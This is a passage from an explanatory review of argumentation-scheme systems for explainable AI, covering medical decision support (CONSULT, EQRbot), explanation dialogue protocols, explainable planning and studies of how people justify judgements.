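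If the bank's model is a neural network, the general premise has to come from outside the model, such as from repayment records, economic research or the experience of loan officers. This matters little for argument from expert opinion, whose main premise rests on the model's track record rather than on a rule inside it. But in an argument from cause or from sign, the bank may be giving Dana a good reason for the refusal that played no part in producing the score, and it ought to tell her so.

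Berman answers the objection that people rarely state their warrants. He argues that listeners can supply the missing premise in "It's cold in here, so let's close the window" because they reason as the speaker does, but nobody can assume this of a machine. In his prototype, a browser game called MindTone, the player guesses whether people are introverts from the music they listen to, with help from a chatbot that runs on logistic regression. In one exchange the chatbot calls a person an introvert because they like high-energy music. When the player doesn't follow, it adds the warrant, that people who like such music are statistically more likely to be introverts. Many players will find that surprising, and they can then trust the prediction less or decide that the rule doesn't fit the particular high-energy songs on this person's list. Berman expects both reactions to improve people's decisions,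 but he knew of no data on whether they do.

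## Systems that fill in scheme templates

Dana's clerk had to find the general premise of his argument outside the bank's model, so he risked giving her a reason that had not affected her score. Some programs avoid this problem by reasoning with argumentation schemes from the start. People write the general premises into the program, which uses them to reach its conclusion and then prints them in a sentence. University researchers built the best-documented examples, many of them for medicine.

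### From a scheme to a sentence

Alison Panisson and his collaborators have worked on such programs since 2014. They call them agents: each one keeps a store of facts, draws conclusions from it and exchanges messages with people or other agents. Panisson and Trajano, in *Towards Neurosymbolic Argumentative Agents*, define a scheme as a name, a conclusion, a set of premises and a set of critical questions. An agent stores it as a rule:

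premises ⇒ conclusion [name]

The double arrow marks the rule as defeasible, and the agent uses the name to look up the critical questions. The main example is a scheme called "role to know", which is related to Walton's argument from position to know.

| Premise of the scheme | Fact in the agent's store |
|---|---|
| Agent has Role | Mary is a doctor |
| People in Role know about Domain | Doctors know about cancer |
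| Agent asserts Conclusion | Mary asserts that smoking causes cancer |
| Conclusion is about Domain | What causes cancer is a question about cancer |

To build an argument, the agent looks for values of the variables that turn every premise into a stored fact. A variable must have the same value wherever it appears. If Mary also asserts that house prices will fall, the agent can't use the scheme to conclude that they will, because its store does not list house prices among the things that doctors know about.

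The agent then asks four critical questions: whether Mary is a doctor, whether she asserted this, whether doctors are in a position to know it, and whether she is reliable. It accepts the argument only if its facts support every premise and a yes to every question. Most of the questions nearly repeat the premises, so in practice the outcome depends on whether Mary is reliable.

Finally, the agent fills in the explanation template, a text with blanks for the agent, role, domain and conclusion. The resulting text states that Mary is a doctor, that doctors know about cancer and that she asserts that smoking causes it, and ends "we should believe that smoking causes cancer". This step takes simple code, which Ferreira, Engelmann and colleagues print in *A Knowledge Base of Argumentation Schemes for Multi-Agent Systems*. The code joins fixed phrases such as "is a" to the values. Each scheme needs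 its own routine, and their collection has about 73 schemes.

In another example, a critical question can settle a disagreement. Two doctors, John and Pietro, make opposite assertions about smoking and cancer, so the agent can build an argument for each side. If its store lists Pietro as unreliable, his argument fails the reliability question and only John's is left.

An agent that strictly applied Panisson's test would reject Mary's argument if it had no information about her reliability, because it couldn't answer yes. The same would apply to any other doctor. In the terms of the Carneades model, the test makes a doctor's reliability an ordinary premise, whereas Gordon and colleagues made an expert's unreliability an exception. A reader of the printed sentence sees that Mary is a doctor but not that the program counted her as reliable, which is the part most open to doubt.

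### Proposing a treatment and attacking it

*Applying Metalevel Argumentation Frameworks to Support Medical Decision Making*, by Kökciyan, Sassoon and colleagues, describes CONSULT, a tablet app for people who have had a stroke. The app combines readings from home sensors, the patient's health record and preferences, and treatment guidelines from NICE, England's clinical guideline body. Its central scheme is for proposing a treatment: given the patient's facts F, the goal is G; treatment T promotes G; therefore T should be considered.

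Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support*, derived this scheme from the value-based version of practical reasoning, which has sixteen critical questions. They worked with one general practitioner (GP) and arrived at four questions about a drug. Each question has its own scheme, which they adapted from one in Walton's catalogue.

| Critical question about treatment T | Scheme for the counter-argument | Walton's original |
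|---|---|---|
| Has T failed this patient before? | Patient medical history | Analogy |
| Has T caused this patient side effects? | Negative side effect | Negative consequences |
| Do the patient's facts rule T out? | Contraindication | Danger appeal |
| Is there another way to reach the goal? | Proposed treatment, for the other drug | Practical reasoning |

This turns a question into an attack. For instance, the contraindication scheme has the premises that using T when F is true will lead to C and that C is a danger, with the conclusion that the doctor should not use T. If the patient's facts fill the slots, the program has a counter-argument, and if they don't, the question has no effect. Sassoon and colleagues distinguish side effects from contraindications because a patient discovers a side effect by taking the drug and may decide to put up with it, whereas a contraindication is clear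 from the patient's details beforehand and rules the drug out.

CONSULT follows the backup evidence theory of critical questions, while Panisson's agents take the opposite approach. Suppose a patient once reacted badly to a drug and nobody recorded it. CONSULT would propose the drug, whereas Panisson's test would block it until somebody confirmed that there had been no reaction. Neither approach suits every clinic, because Panisson's test would block nearly everything where records are patchy, and CONSULT is only as safe as the records are complete.

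Reducing the sixteen questions to four also removed a check on the patient's data. The first question on the longer list is whether the believed circumstances are true, but none of the four is about whether the patient's record is correct. The contraindication scheme has no critical questions because Sassoon and colleagues found none for the danger appeal, so a doctor who thinks the danger is small for a particular patient has no question in the system for raising that objection.

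### Which arguments stand

Tom, an invented patient, is 68 and has high blood pressure and heart failure. The NICE guideline that Sassoon and colleagues used recommends a calcium-channel blocker for people over 55, or a thiazide-like diuretic if there is evidence of heart failure. Their schemes give three arguments for Tom's case.

| Argument | Scheme | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the blocker, because it lowers blood pressure | Proposed treatment | The argument for the diuretic |
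| Do not use the blocker, because Tom has heart failure | Contraindication | The argument for the blocker |
| Consider the diuretic, because it lowers blood pressure | Proposed treatment | The argument for the blocker |

The arguments for the two drugs attack each other because the drugs are alternatives, and Tom should not get both at this step. The arguments and attacks form an argumentation framework, a structure that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Dung's method depends only on which arguments attack which, not on what they are about.

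One procedure accepts the arguments that nothing attacks and rejects whatever they attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. Nothing attacks the heart failure argument, so the procedure accepts it and rejects the argument for the blocker. It then accepts the argument for the diuretic, because the argument for the blocker was its only attacker.

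The grounded extension can be empty, as in Sassoon and colleagues' example of Joey, who is 50 and can take either of two drugs, an ACE inhibitor or an ARB. The arguments for the two drugs attack each other, so there is no unattacked argument to start from. For such cases they use preferred extensions. A set of arguments is admissible if its members do not attack one another and if, whenever something attacks a member, some member attacks it back. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. Joey has two, one for each drug, and he and his GP choose between them.

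A patient's preference can also break the tie, because CONSULT turns each attack into an argument of its own, such as "naproxen defeats ibuprofen". If a patient with back pain has told the app that she prefers ibuprofen, her preference attacks that argument, and the argument for ibuprofen stands.

A doctor's judgement enters in much the same way. Rachel, who is 60, takes a calcium-channel blocker and returns with a headache. A side-effect argument now attacks the argument for the blocker, which leaves the diuretic as the remaining option. But the side-effect scheme has a critical question, whether something else could have caused the headache. The program can't answer this, so the GP has to. If the GP thinks the headache has another cause, that judgement defeats the side-effect argument, and the blocker and the diuretic are tied again.

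### Printing the reasons

Kökciyan, Parsons and colleagues (2021), in *An argumentation-based approach to generate domain-specific explanations*, define the step from argument to text:

- An argumentation scheme is AS = ⟨P, c, V⟩, where P is the set of premises, c the conclusion and V the set of variables.
- An explanation template is E = ⟨AS, t⟩, where t is a text in natural language whose variables all belong to V.
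- An explanation is ⟨E, A⟩, where A is an acceptable argument built from AS, and each variable in t takes the value that it has in A.

In their version of the treatment scheme, the variables are the treatment TR, the goal G and the step S that the patient has reached in the guideline. The template reads "Treatment {TR} should be considered at step {S}", followed by "as it promotes the goal of {G}". For Tom, the program would fill in the diuretic for TR, 1 for S and reducing blood pressure for G.

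The argument for the blocker was not acceptable, so the program prints no sentence for it. The doctor can still find out why it was rejected, because attacks also have schemes and templates. An attack counts as acceptable if the argument behind it is acceptable, and the program prints a sentence for each acceptable attack.

The output can be hard to use. Kökciyan and colleagues work through the case of Baula, a 32-year-old stroke patient whose calcium-channel blocker controls her blood pressure but makes her ankles swell. A side-effect argument attacks the blocker, and an argument that the blocker worked attacks the side-effect argument, so the blocker and the alternative, a diuretic, end up tied. In the preferred extension that favours the diuretic, the program prints that the diuretic should be considered and that the blocker "can be considered as it was an effective treatment". It adds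 that the two "should not be offered together" and that "The scheme sef is a critical question of the scheme se". These sentences report the program's steps, but a GP would have to work out for herself that she can choose either drug.

The case also reveals a bad rule. The argument that defends the blocker requires only that the drug worked, so it would also defend a drug that worked but caused a dangerous reaction.

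The explanations a program can give depend on where its designers put each check. In the CONSULT team's published rules, the calcium-channel blocker becomes an option only if the record doesn't list it as one the patient can't tolerate. Jane is 60, and her history rules the blocker out, so the program never builds an argument for it or one attacking it, and has nothing from which to print a sentence about its absence. Jane gets a reason for the diuretic, but if she asks why she can't have the blocker her neighbour takes, these rules produce no argument that answers her, whereas Tom's framework would.

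### A blood pressure alert

CONSULT also uses schemes for warnings. NICE bases its blood pressure limits on averages, so the app averages Jane's readings over a week and gets 142/86. The rules build an amber alert argument if the upper figure is between 134 and 150, and another if the lower figure is between 84 and 95. No other argument attacks these two, so both are accepted, and the blood pressure box on Jane's screen turns amber. If she asks the app's chatbot why, it replies that the app has raised an amber flag because her measurement is 142, which is "less than 150 and more than 134".

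Sassoon, Kokciyan and colleagues (2020) describe the same feature in *Implementing Argument and Explanation*, with the same template but a different scheme. In that scheme, a mean above 140 implies high blood pressure, the patient's mean is above 140, and therefore she has high blood pressure. The difference would go unnoticed with a reading of 142, but with 137 the scheme would not apply, even though 137 is within the range that the template gives as the reason for an alert. This is probably because NICE uses 140 for readings in a clinic and 135 for averages of readings at home or during a normal day.

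The sentence also leaves out the scheme's conclusion, that the patient has high blood pressure, and it calls an average a measurement. The formal definition allows all of this because it requires the variables in the text to come from the scheme but puts no condition on the fixed words around them.

### What the templates guarantee and what they cost

A program of this kind prints a reason only if it built the corresponding argument, the argument survived every attack, and the values in the sentence are the ones it used. Kökciyan and colleagues sketch a proof that the program prints a sentence for every acceptable argument. The justification is therefore also a faithful model explanation, which Dana's clerk could not offer. But this holds only if the template's writer described the scheme accurately, as the blood pressure alert shows.

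An explanation can match the system's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. In another CONSULT example, Jane has back pain, and the rules propose ibuprofen and naproxen because each reduces pain. Doctors are usually wary of giving either drug to somebody with high blood pressure who has had a stroke, because such drugs can raise blood pressure and the risk of stroke. The rules drop a painkiller only if the patient's history records it as unsuitable, and in the example it doesn't. The sentence about reducing pain would be faithful to the rules but could still lead her to the wrong drug. A clinician who reviews the rules can catch this, and CONSULT's team included one who checked its recommendations.

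The main drawback of these systems is the labour they require. Kökciyan and colleagues say that turning clinical guidelines into rules is difficult, and they want experts in the field involved. Sassoon and colleagues expect less work than for other expert systems, because schemes are abstract and other projects can reuse them. Ferreira and colleagues' collection of 73 schemes only partly supports this expectation. It takes 22 general schemes from Walton and colleagues' compendium and 11 from work on legal cases, but the other 40 serve a single task, allocating hospital beds.

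The generated prose is also stiff. In an invented murder case, Ferreira and colleagues' agent concludes that John killed Joana, based on testimony from a witness named Scarlett. It discounts another witness, Laura, because she is married to John. The printed explanation includes "laura has no credibility to state about john's crime judgment" but never mentions the marriage. It also contains the phrase "as a motive to committed joana's murder".

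The template for the last step has a more serious problem than bad grammar. The underlying scheme has the premise that a motive makes it more likely that a person acted intentionally, but the template concludes flatly that John "has intentionally committed joana's murder". Because the template leaves out the qualification, every sentence the program makes with it will too.

Finally, these templates do not explain how a learned model reaches its output. An agent could put the bank's model in Mary's place and produce this argument: "The model is a credit scorer, credit scorers know about repayment, the model asserts that Dana's risk is 0.31, so we should believe that it is." This would report the agent's reasoning faithfully but would not show how the model arrived at 0.31. The agent would answer the reliability question with an entry that somebody had typed into its store.

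### Changing the words for the audience

Kökciyan and colleagues gave each scheme a single template and left separate versions for patients and professionals to later work. In *PHAX* (2025), İlgen, Dubey and Hattab of the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, proposed a way to adapt the text to different readers. Their framework uses Walton's schemes as patterns for sentences about public health decisions.

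PHAX represents a reader by a profile U with three numbers, for expertise, tolerance of jargon and the depth of explanation she expects. It starts from the full tree of arguments behind a claim a and looks for the part of the tree, T, that suits her best:

T* = argmax Utility(T, U), subject to σ(T, a) ≥ τ(a)

Utility(T, U) = α · Clarity + β · Relevance + γ · LexicalFit

Here σ measures how well the chosen part still supports the claim, and τ is the minimum support acceptable for the task. The weights α, β and γ set how much each quality counts. The program can drop a premise that a patient would not follow if the remaining ones support the claim well enough. Requiring this minimum support is sensible, since without it the clearest explanation might give no reason at all. But İlgen and colleagues do not specify the weights or how to score clarity or relevance.

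One PHAX case is the choice of a simpler term, such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction". The argument for the change is that the simpler term is more common in everyday texts and that a language-processing model detects no loss of meaning. An argument against it is that the simpler term may be ambiguous in a clinic. The reader's role can decide between the two arguments. PHAX can thus use a learned model's output as a premise, but the premise is false if the model is wrong about the meaning.

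İlgen and colleagues illustrate adapted wording with a decision to vaccinate one group before others. A clinician would read "Phase III trial data show 92% efficacy", a policymaker would read that giving this group priority "prevents ICU overload by 45%", and a patient would read that the vaccine "has helped many people like you stay safe". They present these as explanations of one decision for three audiences, but they are different arguments that invite different critical questions. Only the policymaker's version gives a reason for putting this group first. The trial result would be just as good a reason to vaccinate everybody. The patient's version has no figure she could check and doesn't explain why her neighbour got the vaccine before she did.

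No users have tested PHAX. İlgen and colleagues give illustrative cases and leave studies with clinicians, policymakers and patients to future work, whereas CONSULT has been tested in small pilots.

### Systems from 2026

The newest systems keep a core that people can check by hand and use language models for the work that made earlier systems laborious. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people explore the arguments in a case. The website does not use Walton's schemes, but it produces text in a similar way. The program assembles sentences from a glossary that defines each symbol in plain language, using "necessarily" for rules without exceptions and "normally" for defeasible rules.

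Its main example is a lawsuit between Popov and Hayashi over a baseball. The 38 rules in the case yield 77 arguments and 24 attacks. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, he normally did. Under another, his testimony is not enough on its own if it is inconsistent, which has much the same effect as asking whether a witness is reliable. Users can open any conclusion to see the challenges to it and the replies, or suspend an assumption to see which conclusions would change.

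ABDA-NL uses a language model to answer questions about the case from the documents on file and to translate a user's plain English into a proposed rule. The software rejects a malformed rule and prompts the model again, up to three times. The user then sees the rule as a sentence and in formal notation, and nothing changes unless she approves it. After that, a conventional program works out which arguments stand, and all the other features work without a language model.

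The weak point is the user's approval. A user who can't read the formal notation has to judge the rule by its plain-language sentence. If the rule contains a new symbol, the language model also wrote the glossary entry used to produce that sentence. If the entry misdescribes the symbol, the user would see a reasonable sentence that describes a different rule. Bowers and colleagues use a second model call to look for such contradictions, but its warnings do not block the rule.

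Other projects use language models to supply the facts. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents a system in which a language model extracts the details of a case from a description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions these details don't meet and computes a score for each option. Nobody would have to code Tom's heart failure by hand, but if the model missed it, the program would remove the contraindication argument. *rAIson* (2026) describes a platform for building decision-making programs that explain a choice by listing the arguments, preferences and data behind it. Its developers have begun to add learned components for cases where no human expert is available to write the rules.

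Panisson's group uses language models to identify the scheme behind a sentence and supply any premises the speaker left out. In Panisson and Trajano's example, someone argues that we should believe smoking causes cancer because Mary says it does. The model adds the premises that doctors know about cancer and that Mary is a doctor. Most people would accept the first premise, but nothing in the sentence shows that Mary is a doctor. Unless the context reveals her profession, the model has guessed it to fill a slot in the scheme, and the agent then reasons from that guess as if it were a fact.

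## Systems that answer the user's critical questions

In the systems described so far, the program checks most of the critical questions itself. Panisson's agents check that Mary is reliable, and CONSULT checks a drug against the patient's record, before they output any text. But Walton wrote the questions for people who doubt an argument, and a user may have a doubt that the designers didn't anticipate. Some researchers have therefore designed systems in which the user can respond to a justification by asking the critical questions.

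### Explanation as a dialogue

In *Argument Schemes and Dialogue Protocols*, a tribute written after Walton's death in 2020, McBurney and Parsons argue that the best way to assess an explanation is probably a conversation between whoever gives it and whoever wants it. A listener may want to clarify a word, bring out an unstated assumption, find out what else she would have to accept, expose a contradiction, or disagree. They call the replies "responses" rather than "answers" because a reply may not satisfy the person who asked. They also add a seventh question to Walton's six for expert opinion, about whether the expert stands to gain if people accept the claim.

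In one of McBurney and Parsons's examples, an epidemiologist says that no more than six people should meet indoors during the COVID-19 pandemic. If a listener asks for his evidence, he points to a computer simulation. She can then treat the simulation as an expert and ask whether it is reliable, which is a question for professional programmers. According to McBurney and Parsons, programmers who look at such models usually find little documentation and no rigorous testing. The listener's questions now cover both public health and software engineering, and McBurney and Parsons doubt that more than a few people, if any, could judge the replies in all the fields involved. Dana would face the same problem if she asked the bank about its model.

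The explainer may also have other aims. McBurney and Parsons describe the case of Yuri Nosenko, who defected from the Soviet Union to the United States in 1964. The CIA wavered for years over whether he was sincere and officially accepted him as genuine in 1969, though one officer who had worked on the case still argued in 2007 that he was a plant. Each side had reasons to mislead the other about what it believed. A bank has a milder conflict of interest, since it would rather Dana left satisfied than help her find a flaw in its decision. McBurney and Parsons leave the modelling of deception to future work.

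Walton had already described explanation as a dialogue. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises his model, which has an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage. In the closing stage the two people shift to a different kind of dialogue, an examination, which tests whether the person who wanted the explanation now understands. Suppose the clerk tells Dana that the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.20, and she says "I see". An ordinary conversation might end there, but under Walton's model an examination would follow, in which Dana might check her understanding by asking whether a risk of 0.19 would have got her the loan.

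Bex and Walton combined explanation with argument, so that a listener can also challenge what she hears. A program that follows such a model needs rules for each kind of dialogue and for switching between them.

### The moves of an EQR dialogue

McBurney and Parsons sketched a simpler alternative, the explanation–question–response (EQR) dialogue, but did not list its moves. Castagna, McBurney and Parsons (2025) provided that list in *Explanation–Question–Response dialogue*. Their protocol, the rules for who may say what and when, lets participants explain, persuade and question within a single dialogue.

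| Move | What the speaker does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| State | Gives the explanation, or replies to a question | The speaker must defend the statement |
| Ask | Asks for the grounds of something the other side said | The other side must reply or admit to not knowing |
| Deny | Attacks something the other side said | The speaker must defend the denial |
| Concede | Accepts an attack or a reply, or admits to not knowing | The speaker gives up the point |
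| Reject | Refuses to accept an attack or a reply | The two sides disagree on the point |

Other moves let a speaker enter or leave the dialogue, or start or finish a turn. The explainer begins by stating the explanation, and the user has to ask about it or deny it. They then take turns. The explainer must end each turn with the original explanation defended against everything the user has raised, and the user must end each turn with it under attack again. The user may not repeat an attack the explainer has already answered, because the dialogue could otherwise go on for ever.

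The side that runs out of moves must either concede or reject the last point, then leave. If it concedes, it loses, whether it is the user or the explainer. If it rejects the point, the result is a draw, which Castagna and colleagues treat as a rational disagreement between people with different preferences.

In one example, a speaker says it will rain soon because it is windy and there are dark clouds. A second speaker asks why, since it is sunny and not very windy. The first replies that the forecast on Channel 717 predicted rain, and the second denies that Channel 717 is reliable. The first asks whether that is true even of its weather forecasts, and the second says it is especially true of those. The first then concedes and loses.

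In the example, the speaker starts with the clouds and then falls back on the forecast, and the protocol does not require either reason to be the one that first convinced him. A machine that followed these rules could offer a new reason each time the user defeated the last one, without ever reporting what produced its output.

The protocol counts a question as an attack, so one question that the explainer can't answer is enough to defeat the explanation. This applies the shifting burden theory to every question. It suits Dana's case, because the bank holds the records. But it removes Godden and Walton's distinction between asking to probe and asking to object, so a patient who only wants to know what a word means has to attack the explanation to find out.

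Castagna and colleagues prove that the explainer wins or draws exactly when the explanation belongs to an admissible set, meaning a set of arguments that can counter every attack on its members. The result covers only the arguments raised in the dialogue. If Dana never asks whether the model's training data included people like her, the bank can win with an explanation that this question would have defeated.

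Castagna and colleagues also offer a proof that every dialogue the explainer wins transfers understanding to the user. The proof assumes that both sides agreed beforehand on the language and the basic facts. A patient who needs a medical guideline explained often does not share these with the explainer, so the proof assumes much of what it is meant to show. They leave tests with users to future work.

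### A chatbot that answers questions about treatment

The same group had built a chatbot for CONSULT's patients before the full protocol existed. *EQRbot* (Castagna, Garton and colleagues, 2023) bases it on a new argumentation scheme, EQR, which combines argument from expert opinion with value-based practical reasoning. Argument from expert opinion concludes that what the expert says is true, and EQR also covers what would happen if somebody acted on it. For instance, if an architect says that a bridge needs immediate repairs, EQR adds that acting on her opinion will make the bridge sound, which promotes safety.

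Their main example is advice to take paracetamol.

| Premise of the scheme | In the example |
|---|---|
| In the current state R, | The patient's health record, and her fever and headache from COVID-19 |
| acting on opinion α, from expert E in field F, | Giving paracetamol, on the authority of the NICE guidelines, in the medical management of COVID-19 |
| will result in a new state S, | Less fever and headache |
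| which will make proposition A true (or false), | The harmful effects of the virus are under control |
| which will promote some value v | The patient's wellbeing |

The conclusion is that acting on the opinion should make A true and promote v. This is a prediction about what paracetamol will achieve, whereas ordinary practical reasoning ends with what somebody ought to do. The template turns the prediction into advice by adding that the expertise of the NICE guidelines indicates "the administering of paracetamol as an effective treatment". The last premise adds little here, since almost any treatment is meant to promote the patient's wellbeing.

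The scheme has ten critical questions. The following six show how it draws on both of its parents:

- Is the expert trustworthy?
- Does the opinion fall within the expert's field?
- Do other experts' claims fit with A?
- Does the opinion take account of the facts in the current state?
- Could the patient reach the same result by acting on a different expert's opinion?
- Would acting on the opinion promote something bad?

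Neither this list nor CONSULT's four questions about a drug cover whether the patient's record is correct. The list also omits the question about the expert's self-interest, although McBurney and Parsons, who proposed it, helped design the chatbot. The ten questions are the same for every patient, whereas language models can now write critical questions for a particular argument.

Castagna and colleagues illustrate the chatbot with Frida, an invented patient who is pregnant and has COVID-19. After reading the advice, she asks about the choice of expert, and the bot replies that it considers the NICE guidelines the most reliable source. She next asks why this field of expertise is the relevant one. When she then asks about alternatives, the bot tells her that paracetamol is the most suitable drug because she is pregnant. She gets this reason, the one most specific to her, only at the third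 question because the opening message mentions her "previous health record" without saying what is in it.

Each reply comes from another scheme, such as one for choosing the most reliable expert. These schemes assume a ranking of experts and of fields. Frida can find out which source ranks highest and the reason given for its rank, but Castagna and colleagues leave out the critical questions that would let her challenge the ranking itself.

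The bot chooses its replies by comparing words. It asks Frida for the context of her question and then for the question itself. A filter splits both into single words, drops the most common English ones and reduces the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "treatments" becomes "treatment". The bot processes the explanations stored in CONSULT the same way, then sends Frida the one that shares the most words with what she typed.

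With this method the bot can't make up a medical fact, because it only sends explanations that CONSULT has already built from accepted arguments. But it matches words rather than meanings, so if Frida asked "Could it harm my baby?", her question might share no important word with a reply about pregnancy, and the bot could send her a different one. A simple word count also ignores order, so "Is paracetamol safer than ibuprofen?" looks the same as "Is ibuprofen safer than paracetamol?". Castagna and colleagues prove that the bot can deliver every stored explanation a user might want, provided she asks sensible questions within its knowledge. After a mismatch she can try again, but only if she notices that the reply doesn't answer her question.

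The bot also can't handle a question that refers back to something it said earlier. If CONSULT accepts several recommendations, the bot picks one at random. It could therefore present one of Joey's two tied blood pressure drugs as the advice, whereas Sassoon and colleagues left that choice to him and his GP.

Castagna and colleagues evaluated EQRbot without patients, by comparing its features with those of Connie, CONSULT's earlier chatbot. Connie offers a menu of fixed options, while EQRbot accepts free text, retrieves replies instead of following a script, runs on the popular messaging service Telegram, and opens with a full explanation. They count these as improvements on four of the five features compared. The fifth, the reasoning engine, is the same. Free text addresses a complaint from patients who used Connie in a pilot and missed the natural flow of a conversation with their GP. The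 comparison doesn't show whether EQRbot would give patients the right replies or whether they would understand them.

Castagna and colleagues planned a two-week study, with interviews before and after, to find out what patients ask and how satisfied they are. They worried beforehand that if the bot often told people to contact a doctor, they might come to distrust it and ignore the message when it mattered.

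### Asking about a plan

Frida's questions concern experts, who can be wrong in ways the chatbot can't check. A planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions leading to a goal, can check every step of its own argument. *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021) sets out schemes for explaining plans to a user.

The example is a toy world of blocks. Block A sits on B, and B sits on C, which is on the table. The goal is to have C on top of A, with A and B on the table. The plan is to take A off B, take B off C, and put C on A. The summary argument for the plan goes through it state by state:

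- At the start, the planner can take A off B, which leaves A on the table and B on C.
- From there it can take B off C, which leaves all three blocks on the table.
- From there it can put C on A, which produces a state in which all the goals hold.
- Therefore the plan is a solution.

The user can ask four critical questions: whether the plan can be a solution, whether a certain action is possible, whether a certain state can be reached, and whether a certain goal can be achieved. In the example dialogue, she asks the first and gets the summary argument. She then asks whether it is possible to take A off B. The planner replies that A must be on B with nothing on top of it, and that both conditions hold at the start. She has no more questions, so the system records the explanation as acceptable.

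Mahesar proves that the summary argument stands if and only if the plan is valid. The critical questions can therefore expose a plan with an impossible step, but they cannot defeat a valid plan, even a foolish one. For example, if the planner added two steps, taking C off A again and then putting it back, the longer plan would still be valid and would survive all four questions. Walton's critical questions for practical reasoning, which ask about alternatives and side effects, would expose the waste, but the user can't ask them here.

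The proofs also concern an ideal user, who believes only the facts in the planner's model. A user who can see that two of the blocks are stuck together would get a correct explanation of a plan that won't work. *Argument Schemes and a Dialogue System for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar, Hanheide and Parsons, 2023) describes the questions as a way for users to get further information about a plan, which is a better description than "critical".

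### How people explain things to each other

All these designs start from a theory of how an exchange ought to go, whereas Madumal and colleagues started from transcripts. They analysed 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations, Reddit question sessions and court hearings. They labelled each piece of talk as, for example, a "why" question, an explanation, an acknowledgement or an argument, and built a model from the sequences they found.

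Their results support the basic idea behind critical questions. People moved from explaining to arguing and back when a listener questioned a claim, and one explanation could contain several such arguments. Argument was common in the interviews and hearings but uncommon on Reddit and in the conversations with chatbots. The chatbots may have been too limited to argue with, so people might still challenge a better one.

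Walton's examination stage did not appear in the transcripts. Listeners just acknowledged the explanation, and in every type of dialogue except the Reddit sessions, the most common ending was an explanation. Madumal and colleagues therefore left out any separate test of success, and added loops that let a listener keep asking about the same topic. Their finding is a good reason not to expect users to sit through an examination, but it is a weaker objection to Walton, who wanted to establish whether an explanation had worked. People sometimes say they understand when they don't, so a patient may need a check that ordinary conversation leaves out.

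Madumal and colleagues then tested their model with 14 players of Ticket to Ride, a computer game in which players compete to build railway routes. A software agent used an eye tracker to predict the opponent's next moves. A hidden person put the agent's predictions into words, while the players believed they were chatting with the agent. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route through Atlanta to Houston, and a player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The agent agreed because the opponent was now looking there.

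Of the 101 dialogues, 96 (95 per cent) fitted the model. The other five broke its rules on sequence, for example by starting an argument before the agent had answered a question. The hidden person followed the model's rules, so half of each conversation was bound to fit, which makes the result less impressive. The players were all from one university and aged between 23 and 31. The test shows that people can talk to a machine in this pattern, but Madumal and colleagues did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's play or understanding.

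Berman's doctoral thesis, *What do you base that conclusion on?* (2026), looks more closely at the reasons people give for their judgements. He analysed 12 medical dialogues with 130 utterances in total. Four come from consultations at a Norwegian hospital, two from a Swedish medical textbook, and six from conversations between American anaesthetists during brain and nerve surgery. He rewrote each as a conversation with a computer to find out what a system would need to explain itself as the humans did.

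Explicit requests for reasons were rare. Doctors mostly gave a reason unasked, together with the judgement, as when one suggested a new antidepressant because the patient had taken the old one for over two months without effect. This gives some support to EQRbot's practice of explaining its advice before the patient asks, and counts against any design that waits for a critical question. The sample is small. Berman found the Norwegian dialogues partly by searching for the word "why", but that should have made requests for reasons look more common than they are.

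The reasons were also short and incomplete. Speakers usually gave either a fact about the case or a general rule and left the listener to supply the rest. Doctors gave each other figures, such as a blood pressure of 177, but told patients that a value was high or low. One doctor wanted to X-ray a patient's lungs because the oxygen in her blood was "a bit lower than one would expect", which hints at the unstated rule that low oxygen can be a sign of lung trouble. EQRbot's opening message, by contrast, states every premise of the scheme to reduce the number of follow-up questions.

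The patient in the X-ray case asked follow-up questions about how high her oxygen level was, what a low level meant, and whether it could be a sign of poor lung function. The last question is close to one of Hastings's questions for argument from sign. But none of the patients Berman quotes asks whether the doctor is a real expert or whether other experts agree, and such questions make up much of the EQR list. This may be because the doctor was in the room, and people may be more willing to ask such questions about a machine.

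Some questions didn't challenge anything. A patient who had heard that his blood sugar and cholesterol were good asked, "So I'm fairly healthy for my age?" He accepted the evidence and wanted to know what followed from it. The EQR protocol has no natural place for this question, because each of the user's turns must leave the explanation under attack.

Human practice is not always a good model either. When the patient asked what her low oxygen might mean, the doctor called it "terribly unspecific", and Berman thinks the doctor was trying not to worry her. Berman's system instead tells users that it has no information when they ask something it can't work out from its model, such as what caused the low oxygen.

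Berman also collected conversations in which lay people explained personality judgements they had made with the help of AI. He concluded from both sets that people often explain a judgement by arguing for it and leaving out a premise. He used this finding to generate short reasons from linear models and tried them on a tool that predicts the results of spinal surgery. In a design workshop, orthopaedic surgeons found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. This is evidence that professionals can understand such sentences, which is necessary for using them well but does not guarantee it. Berman checked the part of his system that handles follow-up questions by running it on the rewritten dialogues, and he leaves its evaluation to future work.

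## Language models that write justifications by scheme

The systems described so far insert the facts of a case into text that somebody wrote in advance. A language model needs no template. A user can describe any case and tell the model to make a choice and justify it by analogy or by cause, and the model will write a fluent justification. But the facts in that justification may be false, or may have had no effect on the choice.

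### A pilot with job and loan applicants

In 2024, for *The Fallacy of Explainable Generative AI*, Musi and Palmieri asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a data scientist for a technology company and to choose who should get a £15,000 bank loan. GPT-4 had to justify each choice in three sentences, using analogy, cause and effect, or a counterfactual (an argument about what would happen if things were different). They wrote four prompts for each task, ran each prompt 30 times, and labelled all 240 answers by hand.

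| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Hiring | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| With data | Choose between two described applicants and give one justification | Always chose Mary | Always chose James |
| Names only | Choose from three names, step by step, and give one justification | Declined in 74% of runs | Declined in 43% of runs |
| Names with a self-check | The same, then answer a critical question about the justification | Declined in all runs but one | Declined in all runs |
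| Names with three justifications | Justify the choice by all three schemes, test each, and repeat those that pass | Always chose | Always chose |

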